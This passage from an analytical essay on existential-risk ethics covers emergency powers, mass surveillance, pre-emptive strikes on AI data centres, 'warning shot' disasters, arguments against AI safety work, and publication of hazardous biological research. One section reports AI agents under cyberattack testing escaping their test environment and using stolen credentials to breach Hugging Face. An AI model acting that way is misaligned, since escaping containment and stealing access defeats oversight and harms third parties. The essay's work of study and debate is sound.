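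The United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and its provisions still broadly underpin American surveillance. Cremer and Kemp consider nuclear weapons the best test of how governments respond to an existential threat. Because war could come suddenly, the United States let the president alone order a nuclear attack and built up unprecedented secrecy around its armed forces and intelligence agencies. Cremer and Kemp think this made the country less democratic without necessarily making it safer. The effect on democracy has lasted for decades and is clearer than the effect on safety, which is hard to judge because a slower procedure might have weakened deterrence.

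Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt compared countries' constitutions to see whether the powers they give governments in an emergency affect how many people a natural disaster kills. They chose disasters such as earthquakes, floods and droughts because governments don't cause them, though a government's response affects the harm they do. After controlling for severity, they found that more people died where the constitution gave the executive more advantages. Basic rights also suffered more where it was easier to declare an emergency. The study began as a working paper in 2018 and became the journal article *Emergencies*, and a later version appears in *The Effectiveness of Emergency Constitutions after Natural Disasters* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024).

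They hadn't expected the result on deaths, and they think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext for increasing their power. That explains the loss of rights better than it explains the deaths. A power grab might kill people by diverting officials from relief work or suppressing bad news, but a correlation between constitutions and deaths can't show that this happened.

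The study has other limits. Constitutions aren't assigned at random, even though governments don't choose when an earthquake strikes. A country with a history of unrest may have both a powerful executive and poor hospitals, and controlling for the size of the earthquake wouldn't separate their effects. Cremer and Kemp also say the finding concerns the number of emergency provisions a government uses, whereas the *Emergencies* abstract refers to the advantages a constitution confers, which a government may never use.

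It is also unclear how far the result applies to existential threats. Flood relief depends on local officials and volunteers, who may do better without orders from the capital, while stopping a laboratory from releasing a pathogen might depend on one quick decision. On the other hand, political emergencies seem more open to abuse than natural ones. Of the 853 emergency declarations in one dataset, 115 were classed as unlawful, and these were more likely after political turmoil than after natural disasters. An emergency in which a government accused a rival of endangering humanity would be political.

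### Surveillance for a vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His main example is an alternative history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from common materials. Real bombs turned out to need scarce uranium or plutonium, which was partly luck because people could not have known this beforehand.

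Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably prevent small groups from committing acts that nearly everyone condemns, the world can't reliably solve its gravest coordination problems, and people's motives vary so much that some would cause destruction even if it badly harmed them too. He counts the death of 15% of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people, as devastation. Humanity could probably recover from such a loss, so many of the disasters he wants to prevent are near-term catastrophes.

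The remedy depends on the kind of black ball. If a few people with basic biological training could kill millions, governments would need much better preventive policing. If the danger came from states that gain by striking first, or from a profitable process that damages the whole world, the world would need stronger global governance, and watching individuals would do little good.

For the first kind of danger, Bostrom describes a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones that everyone would have to wear. Software would examine the recordings, and officers could send drones or police if someone appeared to be making a weapon. A rough calculation shows why he considers something so extreme. Suppose one person in ten million would use such a weapon, which is 800 people worldwide. If the system missed each of them with a probability of only 0.1%, the chance of stopping all 800 would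 be

0.999^800 ≈ 45%.

If a single successful attack could destroy civilisation, a 99% chance of safety would require missing no more than about one attacker in 80,000. Ordinary policing can't approach that. If each successful attack instead killed a million people, a system that caught half of the attackers would still save many lives, and the case for watching everyone would be weaker.

Cremer and Kemp call this system Bostrom's preferred solution, which overstates his position. Bostrom treats protection against black balls as one reason for surveillance and global governance, and how strong a reason depends on how likely the hypothesis is to be true. He also acknowledges that such powers could support tyranny. However, as Cremer and Kemp point out, his list of policy implications includes worldwide real-time surveillance, which in some scenarios would have to be in place before anyone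 invents the dangerous technology. In a magazine version of the paper, Bostrom and his co-author advise readers who can influence policing or global governance to consider that fundamental changes in those areas may be the only way to stabilise civilisation.

The timing weakens the defence that he recommends surveillance only if the threat is real. If the system has to exist beforehand, governments must build it without knowing whether the threat is real, and they may never find out. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the world is vulnerable, and that surveillance would prevent an existential catastrophe in half of those cases. The expected gain is 5% of the value of the future. If the system had a 6% chance of becoming a permanent tyranny that made the future almost worthless, the expected harm would exceed that gain. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the chance of vulnerability or of tyranny,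 and the agencies that want the system are likely to think the first is high and the second low.

Belfield rejects the proposal on practical grounds. The existential risks so far have come mainly from armed forces and large companies, and he expects the same of AI and new biotechnology. Monitoring every individual would therefore reduce risk only slightly, not enough to justify it. Cremer and Kemp add that there is little or no evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States. These are good reasons not to build the system now, but they would no longer be persuasive if weapons of mass destruction became easy to make at home. Belfield has no separate answer for that case, and treats restrictions on liberty there as another version of the classic problem for consequentialism.

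Cremer and Kemp would rather stop dangerous technologies from being developed, and they think Bostrom dismisses this too quickly. He and his co-author said that halting technological development was hardly realistic and would itself be a catastrophe. As a counterexample, Cremer and Kemp cite the 1976 convention against hostile modification of the environment, which seems to have curtailed research on using weather as a weapon. But states gave up little by signing it. A ban on something that rivals badly want would need inspections and a way to respond to countries that refused them, so it might not avoid coercion either.

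### Attacking a state to stop a technology

In his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, Bostrom imagined a country that decides to develop tiny self-replicating robots able to destroy the biosphere, in a world where no treaty controls them. Cremer and Kemp quote his conclusion that other states must interpret the mere decision to go ahead "as an act of aggression". He thought this could justify violating the country's sovereignty before it has attacked anyone.

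His conditions are narrow, since the technology has to threaten extinction and international control has to be absent. But the state that wants to attack also decides whether those conditions are met. Two rivals working on the same technology could each describe the other's programme as aggression and its own as defence. The doctrine is meant to deter dangerous research, but it could give each rival a reason to hide its work or to finish before the other attacked.

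The best-known recent proposal for force came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped found the field of AI safety. In a March 2023 essay for *Time*, he called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large AI training runs. He wanted states to be willing to destroy an illegal data centre by airstrike, and nuclear powers to accept some risk of nuclear exchange if necessary to stop such runs. Critics accused him of calling for nuclear attacks. He replied that he had proposed conventional strikes to enforce an international agreement, and that the nuclear risk would come from the other side's retaliation. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares kept the main idea. They wrote that if a country insisted on building a dangerous data centre, the treaty powers should first explain their fear and ask it to stop. If that failed, they should destroy the site by sabotage or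 conventional attack, even if the country threatened nuclear retaliation.

The case for striking a data centre can rest entirely on the lives of people alive today. Suppose a strike has a 10% chance of starting a nuclear war that kills five billion people, or 500 million expected deaths. If leaving the data centre alone has a 50% chance of killing all eight billion people alive, the strike prevents four billion expected deaths. With the same war risk, the strike would reduce expected deaths as long as the chance of extinction without it was above 6.25%. Yudkowsky thinks the chance is at least 50%, so on his beliefs someone who cares only about living people should support the strike.

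Longtermism makes a difference below that point. If the data centre adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk of extinction, the strike prevents eight million expected deaths among living people and causes 500 million. With V at 10^16, the strike could still pass, but only if c is below 1%. For a war that kills five billion people, c could easily be higher. If c is 5%, the strike adds 0.5 percentage points of existential risk and removes 0.1.

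Most of the disagreement with Yudkowsky is therefore about how dangerous the data centre is, and governments would have to judge that quickly, from disputed evidence. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over weapons of mass destruction that Iraq turned out not to have. Judging whether a particular training run will produce an uncontrollable AI is probably harder than finding out whether a country has chemical weapons. Yudkowsky's best answer is that states already threaten force to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, and that a clear threat, backed by a treaty and inspections, would make an actual strike less likely. That depends on the major AI powers joining the treaty. If one of them stayed out, a strike on its data centre would be an attack on a nuclear-armed state.

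### How much moral constraints rule out

Greaves and MacAskill's argument about what we ought to do applies only where there are no serious moral constraints, so it allows for people's rights in the same way maxipok does. But it neither requires nor forbids acts such as bombing Germany, so whatever forbids them has to come from another part of morality.

Some moral constraints forbid extreme acts less firmly than others. Many people think it is wrong to kill one person to save two, but that it might be permissible to kill one to save a very large number. Suppose killing is permissible only if it saves at least 1,000 expected lives for each life it takes. The strike on Germany saves 120 for each life it takes, so it is wrong. If the lunatic's chance of success rises from one in a million to one in 100,000, the strike saves 1,200 and becomes permissible. A constraint of this kind makes extreme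 acts rarer, but a large enough estimate of future lives can always override it. With Greaves and MacAskill's largest figure, 10^45 future lives, the constraint would hardly ever matter.

Someone could keep the limit but count only existing people towards it. Since the world has only 96 times as many people as Germany, the strike would never be permissible, even if the weapon were certain to work and the Germans were going to die anyway. Häggström's absolute constraint has the same result. Many people will find that hard to accept, but few real decisions involve anything close to such certainty.

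Absolute constraints also need a rule about risk. Almost any security policy slightly raises some people's chance of dying. The measure in the worked example does so by raising the probability of war by 0.1%. A constraint against imposing any risk would rule out most of what governments do, and one that applied only to certain or intended deaths would allow Yudkowsky's strike if the building it hit were empty. The freedom tag is even harder to rule out this way, because it needn't kill anyone. Most people who believe in a right to privacy allow exceptions for searches and quarantines, so they would have to explain why a much greater danger doesn't justify a much greater exception.

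Another reply concerns reputation. In *The Precipice*, Ord warns people working on existential risk that one person acting without integrity could discredit the whole cause. Similarly, a state that had bombed another over a small probability would have more trouble persuading others to share information about pathogens or admit inspectors to laboratories. This lost cooperation adds to ce in the model, so even a strict follower of maxipok has to count it.

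The danger of false alarms strengthens this reply. Suppose one in every thousand apparent emergencies requires a pre-emptive attack, and leaders recognise 99% of the true cases but also attack in 5% of the others. They would carry out about 50 mistaken attacks for each justified one. If each mistaken attack raised existential risk by even a tenth of a percentage point, the justified one would have to lower it by more than five points for the policy to reduce risk overall. A government might therefore reduce existential risk by ruling out such attacks, including the few that would have been justified. But the benefit of this rule also depends on probabilities, so a leader who could act in secret, or who was convinced that this case was the exception, would still have a reason to break it.

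Refusing all coercion can also harm people. In the discussion of Singer's column, one reader argued that failing to act can itself be an atrocity, citing rich countries' failure to intervene in the Rwandan genocide. Another replied that people can be committed to preventing atrocities and still have an overriding commitment never to commit one. This principle seems right for the German strike, and it still permits considerable force, since soldiers can stop a massacre without committing one. It is less helpful for judging an airstrike that might provoke a nuclear war, because those who order the attack don't intend the deaths but knowingly make them more likely.

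Cremer and Kemp would leave such choices to the people who would bear the risk, with citizens' assemblies examining policies on existential risk and a wider public approving them. This is a sensible check on plans that governments make years ahead, but it is less reliable once an emergency begins. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026) found in *Covid and the Constitution* that unlawful states of emergency during the pandemic were substantially more likely among democracies. The risk was also higher in countries with better rule of law, perhaps because a government there has more rules to break, and in countries whose constitutions had more permissive emergency provisions. Legislators can tighten those provisions before a crisis, while there is time to debate them.

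## Whether smaller disasters that serve as warnings should be welcomed

A limited disaster could make humanity safer by frightening people into preventing a worse one. People who work on AI risk call such an event a warning shot, a term they also use for near misses in which nobody dies. In the model of near-term trade-offs, a warning shot has a negative c because it lowers existential risk on balance. Someone following maxipok therefore has to count it as a benefit, and may have to let it happen.

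Suppose an AI disaster would kill a million people, and c is −0.01%. A safety measure whose only effect is to make the disaster ten percentage points less likely would save 100,000 expected lives but raise existential risk by 0.001 percentage points. With V at 10^16, that increase is an expected loss of 100 billion lives, so maxipok rules out the measure. Someone who counts only the eight billion people now alive would accept it, because the added existential risk is an expected loss of 80,000 lives, fewer than the 100,000 saved.

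A disaster that killed a million people would save more living people than it killed if it cut existential risk by more than 0.0125 percentage points. Even people who give future generations no weight would then have reason to welcome it. Counting 10^16 future lives lowers the threshold to one in ten billion, a reduction too small for anyone to detect, so far more disasters would be worth having.

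The value of c also depends on what would have happened without the disaster. If there was an even chance that governments would have taken the same precautions anyway, the disaster's benefit is half as large. Anyone who welcomes a disaster must therefore be fairly pessimistic about persuading people in other ways.

### The doomed climber

In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) apply similar reasoning to safety work itself. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. If she falls now, she will break a few bones, but with the chalk she will climb higher before she falls, and may die. Anyone who cares about her should therefore refuse.

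Their argument about AI has the same structure.

1. A safety failure will occur. (They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. We should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if people do safety work than if they don't.
4. Nobody should do something that they expect to make things worse.

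The argument's conclusion is that people should not do AI safety work. Cappelen and his co-authors present this as a puzzle and ask readers which premise they would reject. They don't extend the argument to sterilising surgical instruments or locking doors, because sterilised instruments don't grow more dangerous over time and locking doors doesn't lead to worse burglaries.

A small calculation shows how the argument works. Suppose a failure this year would do one unit of damage, and the damage grows by a factor g each year. If the chance of a first failure is h in every year, the expected damage when it comes is

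h ÷ [1 − (1 − h)g].

If the damage a failure would cause grows by 20% a year (g = 1.2) and the chance of failure is 50% each year, the expected damage from the first failure is 1.25 units. If safety work halves the annual chance to 25%, the expected damage doubles to 2.5 units.

But this argument assumes that the danger continues until something fails. If a ban or reliable safeguards ended the danger within six years, the safety work would lower the expected damage by raising the chance of getting through that period without a failure. The argument is therefore much weaker for anyone who accepts the time of perils hypothesis and expects the danger to pass soon.

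### Optimism, mitigation and holism

Optimists reject the first premise. Cappelen and colleagues reply that making failures rarer isn't enough, since each one would then come later and do more harm. Safety would have to improve faster than the danger grows, and they give three reasons to doubt that it can. Every safeguard relies on fallible people, rules or switches, which limits how reliable it can be. Safety also gets harder to improve as it nears perfection, just as the centre of a dartboard is harder to hit than the board, while a powerful system can do enormous damage without being aimed. And if AI itself helps provide the protection, its power to protect and its power to harm may fluctuate. Even a brief period in which the power to harm is greater could be disastrous, and more so the later it comes.

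Mitigation means limiting the damage from a failure, as a net under the climber would. It challenges the second premise, since a later failure need not be worse if people are better protected. Cappelen and colleagues answer that mitigation depends on the same fallible people, and that undoing damage takes much more precision than causing it. Mitigation may also delay the first failure until AI is more dangerous. They do accept measures like handles fixed to the rock, which make a fall less likely and give a falling climber something to grab. This is a large concession, because much real safety work does both. Isolating a model during tests, for example, makes an escape less likely and gives staff more time to stop one.

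Holists also consider what happens after the first failure. In one of the paper's examples, a terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. Saving it makes the first successful attack 15 times as deadly, but is clearly right. Cappelen and colleagues treat this as a challenge to the third premise. It seems to be a better objection to the second, because saving the village makes the first disaster bigger but still makes the world as a whole better.

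They reply that the later attacks are certain in the example but not in the case of AI. If the village's destruction put the town on its guard, saving the village might lead to more deaths than it prevented. AI that seems safe might also attract more investment, which would bring a final catastrophe sooner. The point about the village assumes that disasters make people more careful, the same assumption that makes c negative.

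Another kind of holist thinks that people would learn more from a serious failure than from a minor one. Cappelen and colleagues answer that if safety work makes one climb worse, it makes every later climb worse too. But they admit in a footnote that they have no decisive answer to someone who thinks a severe first failure would end all climbing but a mild one would not. If that person is right, safety work could be worth doing even on their other premises, because it would make the first failure large enough to stop AI development. Holists can also argue that the benefits of AI outweigh even a final catastrophe, though Cappelen and colleagues consider this argument too speculative to rely on.

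A commenter on the LessWrong page for *AI Safety* objects that the climbing example doesn't fit a pause, the main safety measure many people want. A pause is more like asking the climber to stop where she is. This is a good objection to applying the argument to everything called AI safety, though the paper mentions a ban on some AI research as a possible implication. The argument is stronger against work that makes AI reliable enough to sell.

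The published replies concern a companion paper, *AI Survival Stories* (2025), which Cappelen and Hawthorne wrote with Simon Goldstein. *AI Survival Stories* argues that humanity could survive in four ways: AI never becomes powerful enough to be a threat, people ban it in time, its goals don't lead it to destroy humanity, or people can reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. Svarc (2025), in *Defending Alignment*, objects that the paper hasn't shown that powerful AI would enter into destructive conflict with humans. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that they never took their challenges to prove that attempts to align AI with human values will fail, only to make success less likely. That is a reasonable defence of the companion paper, but it fits poorly with the climbing argument, which assumes certain failure. Svarc's objection doesn't refute the first premise, because an AI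 system could kill 10,000 people by accident without any conflict.

### What people learned from three disasters

In January 1967, a fire during a launch rehearsal killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1. NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to trace the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line, in a cabin filled with pure oxygen. They changed the design, and six of the seven crews that NASA later sent to land on the Moon succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book, use the case to show what learning from a disaster requires. They think AI companies fall far short of this standard. When a model misbehaves, its developer can't trace the cause as NASA's engineers did, and usually retrains the model until the behaviour becomes rare.

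The explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986 killed about 30 people within a few months, and estimates of later cancer deaths run into the thousands. By September, governments had agreed on treaties about early notice of nuclear accidents and help for the countries affected. Soviet engineers modified the other reactors of the same type. However, some of the response was too weak, as the remaining reactors at Chernobyl went back into service and the last of them ran until 2000. Some of it also targeted the wrong reactors. Italy closed all its nuclear plants by 1990, although their designs did not share the flaw that had contributed to the explosion.

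COVID-19 killed at least 15 million people. Scientists developed vaccines within a year, and members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement in 2025. But they left the rules on sharing pathogen samples to later negotiations, and the United States took no part because it was leaving the organisation. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the lack of controls on gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more infectious or deadlier, more revealing. Biosecurity experts had warned about laboratory leaks for years, and after the pandemic many thought one might have caused it. Yet in August 2025 the research was still largely unrestricted worldwide, although the United States seemed inclined to stop funding it. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that a ban may now be harder to get than before the pandemic, because the issue has become more political.

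The pandemic is weaker evidence of what would follow a disaster with a clear cause, since researchers still dispute how it began. But the role of AI in a disaster could also be unclear. If a terrorist released an engineered virus, investigators might never learn whether an AI system had helped to design it.

Of the three disasters, NASA's killed the fewest people and led to the most complete response. The pandemic killed the most, but some of the most obvious dangers remained afterwards. Three cases can't establish a rule, but they count against the assumption that a deadlier warning brings better protection. NASA knew the cause, controlled the spacecraft and had a strong interest in making it safe, whereas no single organisation was in that position after the pandemic.

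If people can learn from small events, a warning might not have to kill anyone. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down without causing any known injuries, and within a year American nuclear companies had set up an institute to inspect their plants and improve training. But a near miss is easier to ignore than a deadly accident. In 1983, tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania showed that lowering the control rods could briefly raise the power of a Chernobyl-type reactor. The Soviet authorities did not correct the fault, and three years later it contributed to the explosion at Chernobyl.

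A disaster can also weaken the institutions needed to prevent the next one. The American government cited the World Health Organization's handling of COVID-19 as a reason for leaving it. Suppose a disaster followed by a good response would cut existential risk by one percentage point, and a disaster without one would raise it by 0.25 points. The disaster lowers the risk on average only if the chance of a good response is above 20%. Anyone hoping for a warning shot needs evidence that the chance is that high, and the record after COVID-19 doesn't provide it.

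### The Hugging Face breach

A serious near miss occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had reduced some of the models' safeguards and thought the test environment was isolated. AI agents running on the models reached the internet and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to look for information that would help them complete the test. *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026) quotes Soares, who called the breach "a warning shot to not make them smarter" and said that heeding it would probably require global cooperation.

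As a warning, the breach is unlikely to unite people behind one policy, because they drew such different lessons from it. Soares took it as a reason to stop making AI smarter, while Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said it proved that safety requires openness and broad access to AI for defenders. Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* reports that Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objected to the word "rogue". In her view, people were confusing autonomy with a badly designed reward for a task that OpenAI had given the models. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, argues that self-serving hype about the incident was steering regulators towards the wrong fixes.

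The breach quickly affected American politics. Henrys reports in *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident as lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* that members of the House of Representatives soon proposed letting the government shut down models that endanger lives or the economy, and that a bipartisan group of six proposed independent security audits of the most powerful models. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation. The Blaze's *As AI panic spreads, Josh Hawley launches federal investigation* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also cited the breach when he called for slower AI development.

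Some of the response had begun earlier. Financial Express' *AI kill switch coming soon?* notes that President Trump had signed an order in June creating a framework for vetting the most advanced models before release, and that a bill on reporting AI incidents was already before Congress. Before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, Senator Mark Warner had also proposed mandatory testing by the National Security Agency. These plans can't count as effects of the breach, though it may have helped their supporters.

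By the end of September, the breach had led to bills, an investigation and a lawsuit, but lawmakers were still debating binding rules. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, describes a hearing ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure at which Hawley was still asking why developers shouldn't have to pay for damage their systems cause. Senators disagreed about whether slowing AI would give China the lead. So a near miss without any deaths can put a danger on the political agenda, but passing a law takes much longer, and AI may improve a great deal in the meantime.

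The most dangerous systems might also give no warning. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence wouldn't make clumsy mistakes that people could survive and learn from, so any disaster that served as a warning would come from a weaker system. Companies could then respond that they need smarter AI to prevent a repeat. Vredenburgh (2025), replying to *AI Survival Stories*, raises the same problem for dangers that build up gradually. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that ran short of cash could borrow from one another, so their difficulties didn't lead to stricter rules until the whole system was fragile. She recommends stress tests, which can reveal such weaknesses before an accident happens.

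### Causing, allowing and preparing to use a disaster

Three people may want the same ban but pursue it differently. A saboteur makes an AI system fail, a regulator relaxes safety rules in the hope that one will fail, and a campaigner drafts a law in case one fails. Under maxipok, only the effect on existential risk matters, so none of these acts is ruled out in principle. Most people would think the saboteur's act far worse than the campaigner's, for the same reasons they accept constraints on killing.

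The regulator's case is harder. Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and Its Discontents*, interpret *AI Survival Stories* as proposing to allow accidents and then exploit them. They doubt that it is permissible to greatly increase the chance of serious harm for the sake of a ban that might never come and might not be necessary. Vredenburgh adds that a regulator who keeps the rules weak to cause an accident uses its victims as a mere means. On one common moral principle, a regulator who kept the rules weak to promote economic growth would not be using the victims this way, even if the same people died. But that regulator wouldn't be trying to produce a warning, so a useful one would come only by luck.

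Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that they support neither causing nor allowing accidents. They want campaigners to have resources ready so that if an accident happens, it leads to effective policy. They grant that their strategy might make accidents more likely, and that in a broad sense anyone who doesn't do everything possible to prevent an accident allows it. But they point out that nobody does everything possible, and they think "allowing" an accident usually means failing to stop it when you knew you could and people expected you to act.

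This distinction seems right, and preparation can matter a great deal. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks. Some officials had already wanted to do this, and the attacks gave them an excuse. Supporters of better AI policy could likewise draft bills and recruit allies before a disaster, though they should expect their opponents to prepare too.

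However, if a campaigner has a bill ready, a disaster is more likely to lead to protection, which makes c more negative. This gives someone following maxipok a stronger reason to let the disaster happen. A campaigner who wants to avoid that conclusion needs a commitment to preventing accidents that doesn't depend on the value of c.

Sterri and Skjelbred suggest using the unrest caused by rapid automation instead. They argue that mass unemployment would be harder to dismiss as a technical fault, and that labour movements could demand a worldwide ban. They think it might be necessary to speed up automation and oppose policies that soften its effects, so that people are angry enough. They accept that this could increase the number of skilled people willing to misuse AI, strengthen authoritarian movements and make nuclear war more likely. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne doubt this would work,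 because they know of no good example of unrest over jobs leading to a permanent ban on automation across an industry. The nearest they can find is New Jersey's rule against drivers pumping their own petrol. They add that angry workers in America have little influence on AI policy in China.

The automation plan has another weakness, which Sterri and Skjelbred admit. People who have done nothing to prevent a harm are unlikely to be trusted when they campaign against it, so one group would have to speed up automation while another organised the displaced workers. The plan might collapse if the public found out. A group that tries to prevent accidents and has a bill ready in case one occurs does not depend on secrecy.

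## Publishing or withholding hazardous biological research

If a biologist finds that a small change makes a virus deadlier, publishing the result could help others prepare but may also help an attacker copy it. Withholding it may leave everyone without a treatment when they need one.

Such a result is an information hazard, Bostrom's term for a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The research behind it is dual-use, which means that its results can be used both to protect people and to harm them. Much of biology is dual-use in a weak sense, since knowing how a drug works might help someone make a microbe that resists it. Douglas (2014), in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, describes the harder cases, in which someone such as a scientist, journal editor or government official is considering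 a project that will probably create or spread scientific knowledge. People could use that knowledge well or badly, and the risk of bad use is serious enough that it is unclear whether the project is morally permissible.

### Why openness and secrecy can both backfire

*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) argues that secrecy about hazardous research can itself be dangerous, so the common view of these decisions as a trade between the benefits of openness and the safety of secrecy is too simple. When a hazardous experiment is kept secret, well-meaning scientists are likely to repeat it by accident, and other laboratories can't work on a defence. Late secrecy can be worse than none, because a public row over whether to suppress a paper shows attackers which work the experts fear most and rewards scientists who want notoriety.

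Whether publication does more harm than good depends partly on who might misuse the result. A hostile state may be able to exploit a finding that is useless to a terrorist without money, equipment or laboratory experience. If the likely misusers are few and sophisticated, they probably know the result already or will soon find it, so publishing it mostly helps defenders. But if there are many unskilled misusers, publishing may give them even an easy discovery that most of them might never make alone. The balance also depends on how much the result adds to public knowledge and whether anyone can use it to build a defence.

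A small model shows how these factors interact. Suppose an attacker will use the result if they have it, and would rediscover it without help with probability q. Publication gives them the result for certain but lets defenders prevent a fraction f of the deaths. If an attack without any defence would kill H people, the expected number of deaths is (1 − f)H with publication and qH without it. Publication therefore saves lives if

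q + f > 1.

The table gives expected deaths for H = 100 and f = 30%. The last column assumes that only trusted laboratories receive the result, that nothing leaks, and that these laboratories prevent 20% of the deaths.

| Threat | q | Published | Withheld | Shared with trusted laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State weapons programme | 90% | 70 | 90 | 72 |
| Small group with little training | 5% | 70 | 5 | 4 |
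| Wild virus that will evolve the same trait | 100% | 70 | 100 | 80 |

Publication is best against the state and the wild virus, but by far the worst against the small group. If the three threats are equally likely, limited sharing averages the fewest deaths, at 52, compared with 65 for withholding and 70 for publication. Lewis and colleagues also favour options between full openness and full secrecy, such as checking who gets access to a result, or publishing it without pointing out how someone could misuse it. They warn that each option has drawbacks and may stop working as scientific papers become easier for outsiders to understand.

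The model exaggerates the danger of most papers, because an attacker usually needs several pieces of knowledge. Lewis and colleagues think that one piece matters less when many others are missing, and that the hardest piece to discover matters most. The hardest piece may be a practical skill that no paper describes. But a harmless piece that has been published can become dangerous if a technique gets much cheaper, and by then nobody can withdraw it. A scientist who withholds a result can still publish it next year, which is a reason for some delay when the hazard is unclear.

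### Mousepox

In 2001, Australian researchers looking for a way to control mouse populations reported that a modified mousepox virus had killed mice vaccinated against the ordinary virus. Mousepox is related to smallpox, which killed about 30% of the people it infected before vaccination eradicated it. The result raised fears that someone could make smallpox resist its vaccine in the same way.

The Australian government decided that publication was safer, largely because another group might make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising what it could do. Critics thought that information about manipulating smallpox could only endanger society. Another group at the same institution argued that the result had been predictable, so the researchers should never have tried the experiment. Some experts were grateful for the paper because it showed that a vaccine alone might not be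 enough against smallpox, and it prompted work on drugs.

If the result was predictable, publishing it did less good and less harm than it seemed to, because expert defenders and attackers learned little from it. The paper mattered most to people who would not have predicted the result, including careless researchers and poorly trained attackers.

Lewis and colleagues think the worst outcome, a release of vaccine-resistant smallpox, would threaten civilisation, so the case for publication may have had to meet a higher standard than usual, but they don't say whether it did. Under maxipok, anyone who foresaw the result would have rejected the experiment, because controlling mice does nothing for humanity's survival and so can't justify even a tiny added risk to it. Once the result existed, maxipok would probably have favoured telling smallpox researchers privately. Full publication would have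 been better only if it prompted drug research that reduced existential risk by more than the paper increased it, and nobody has measured either effect.

An attacker would also have needed smallpox itself, which officially survives in only two laboratories. That barrier looks lower than it did in 2001. By January 2018, other researchers had published a paper on making horsepox, a close relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA.

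### H5N1 influenza

H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people but often kills those it infects. By early 2018 the World Health Organization had counted 860 confirmed cases and 454 deaths, a fatality rate of about 53%. The true rate is probably lower, since doctors are more likely to test people who are very ill. The 1918 influenza pandemic had a fatality rate of about 2.5% and killed at least 50 million people.

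In September 2011 the virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his Dutch laboratory had made H5N1 contagious between ferrets, the usual animal model for human influenza. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group reached a similar result by a different route. The American government had funded the work, and its biosecurity advisory board recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* omit key details of the methods. In January 2012 leading influenza researchers agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. The board reversed its advice in 2012, after the scientists revised the papers and gave further reasons to think the papers would benefit public health.

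Evans, Selgelid and Simpson (2022), in *Reconciling Regulation with Scientific Autonomy in Dual-use Research*, estimate that a pandemic of transmissible H5N1 as deadly as the ordinary virus could kill between 20 million and 1.6 billion people. They add that the laboratory strains were less deadly, at least in ferrets.

Supporters of publication wanted health agencies to know which mutations to look for in birds. All the mutations in Fouchier's virus already existed in nature, though not together in one strain, so the wild virus might have been evolving in that direction anyway. Opponents thought the scientists had created a danger rather than studied an existing one, and that publishing the sequences would save an attacker much of the work. Lewis and colleagues count nature among the "bad actors" because secrecy "helps" the wild virus by hampering surveillance, much as disclosure helps deliberate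 attackers.

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 1% chance per decade of a natural H5N1 pandemic, and that publication improves surveillance enough to cut that chance by a twentieth, or 0.05 percentage points. If a deliberate release would kill as many people as a natural pandemic, publication saves lives as long as it raises the chance of a release by less than 0.05 points. Now suppose a release is ten times as likely as a natural pandemic to lead to existential catastrophe, perhaps because an attacker would strike many cities at once. Under maxipok, publication is then acceptable only if it raises the chance of a release by less than 0.005 points. Maxipok would therefore have set a stricter limit than a count of deaths, but someone who thought surveillance very effective could still have used the rule to defend publication.

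### Botulinum toxin H

In 2013 American scientists reported a new type of botulinum toxin, one of the most poisonous substances known. They found that the antitoxins for the seven known types did not neutralise it. Because no treatment seemed to exist, they asked to publish without putting the toxin's genetic sequence in a public database, and the journal agreed.

The seemingly responsible decision to withhold the sequence greatly reduced the number of laboratories that could work on an antitoxin and made the original finding harder to check. When other laboratories received samples of the bacterium, they found that the toxin was a hybrid of known types and that the existing antitoxin for type A neutralised it. The gap in treatment that had led the scientists to withhold the sequence did not exist. A commentary on the reassessment warned that it is unethical to hold back competitors for personal,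 professional or commercial reasons, though this doesn't show that the discoverers had such motives.

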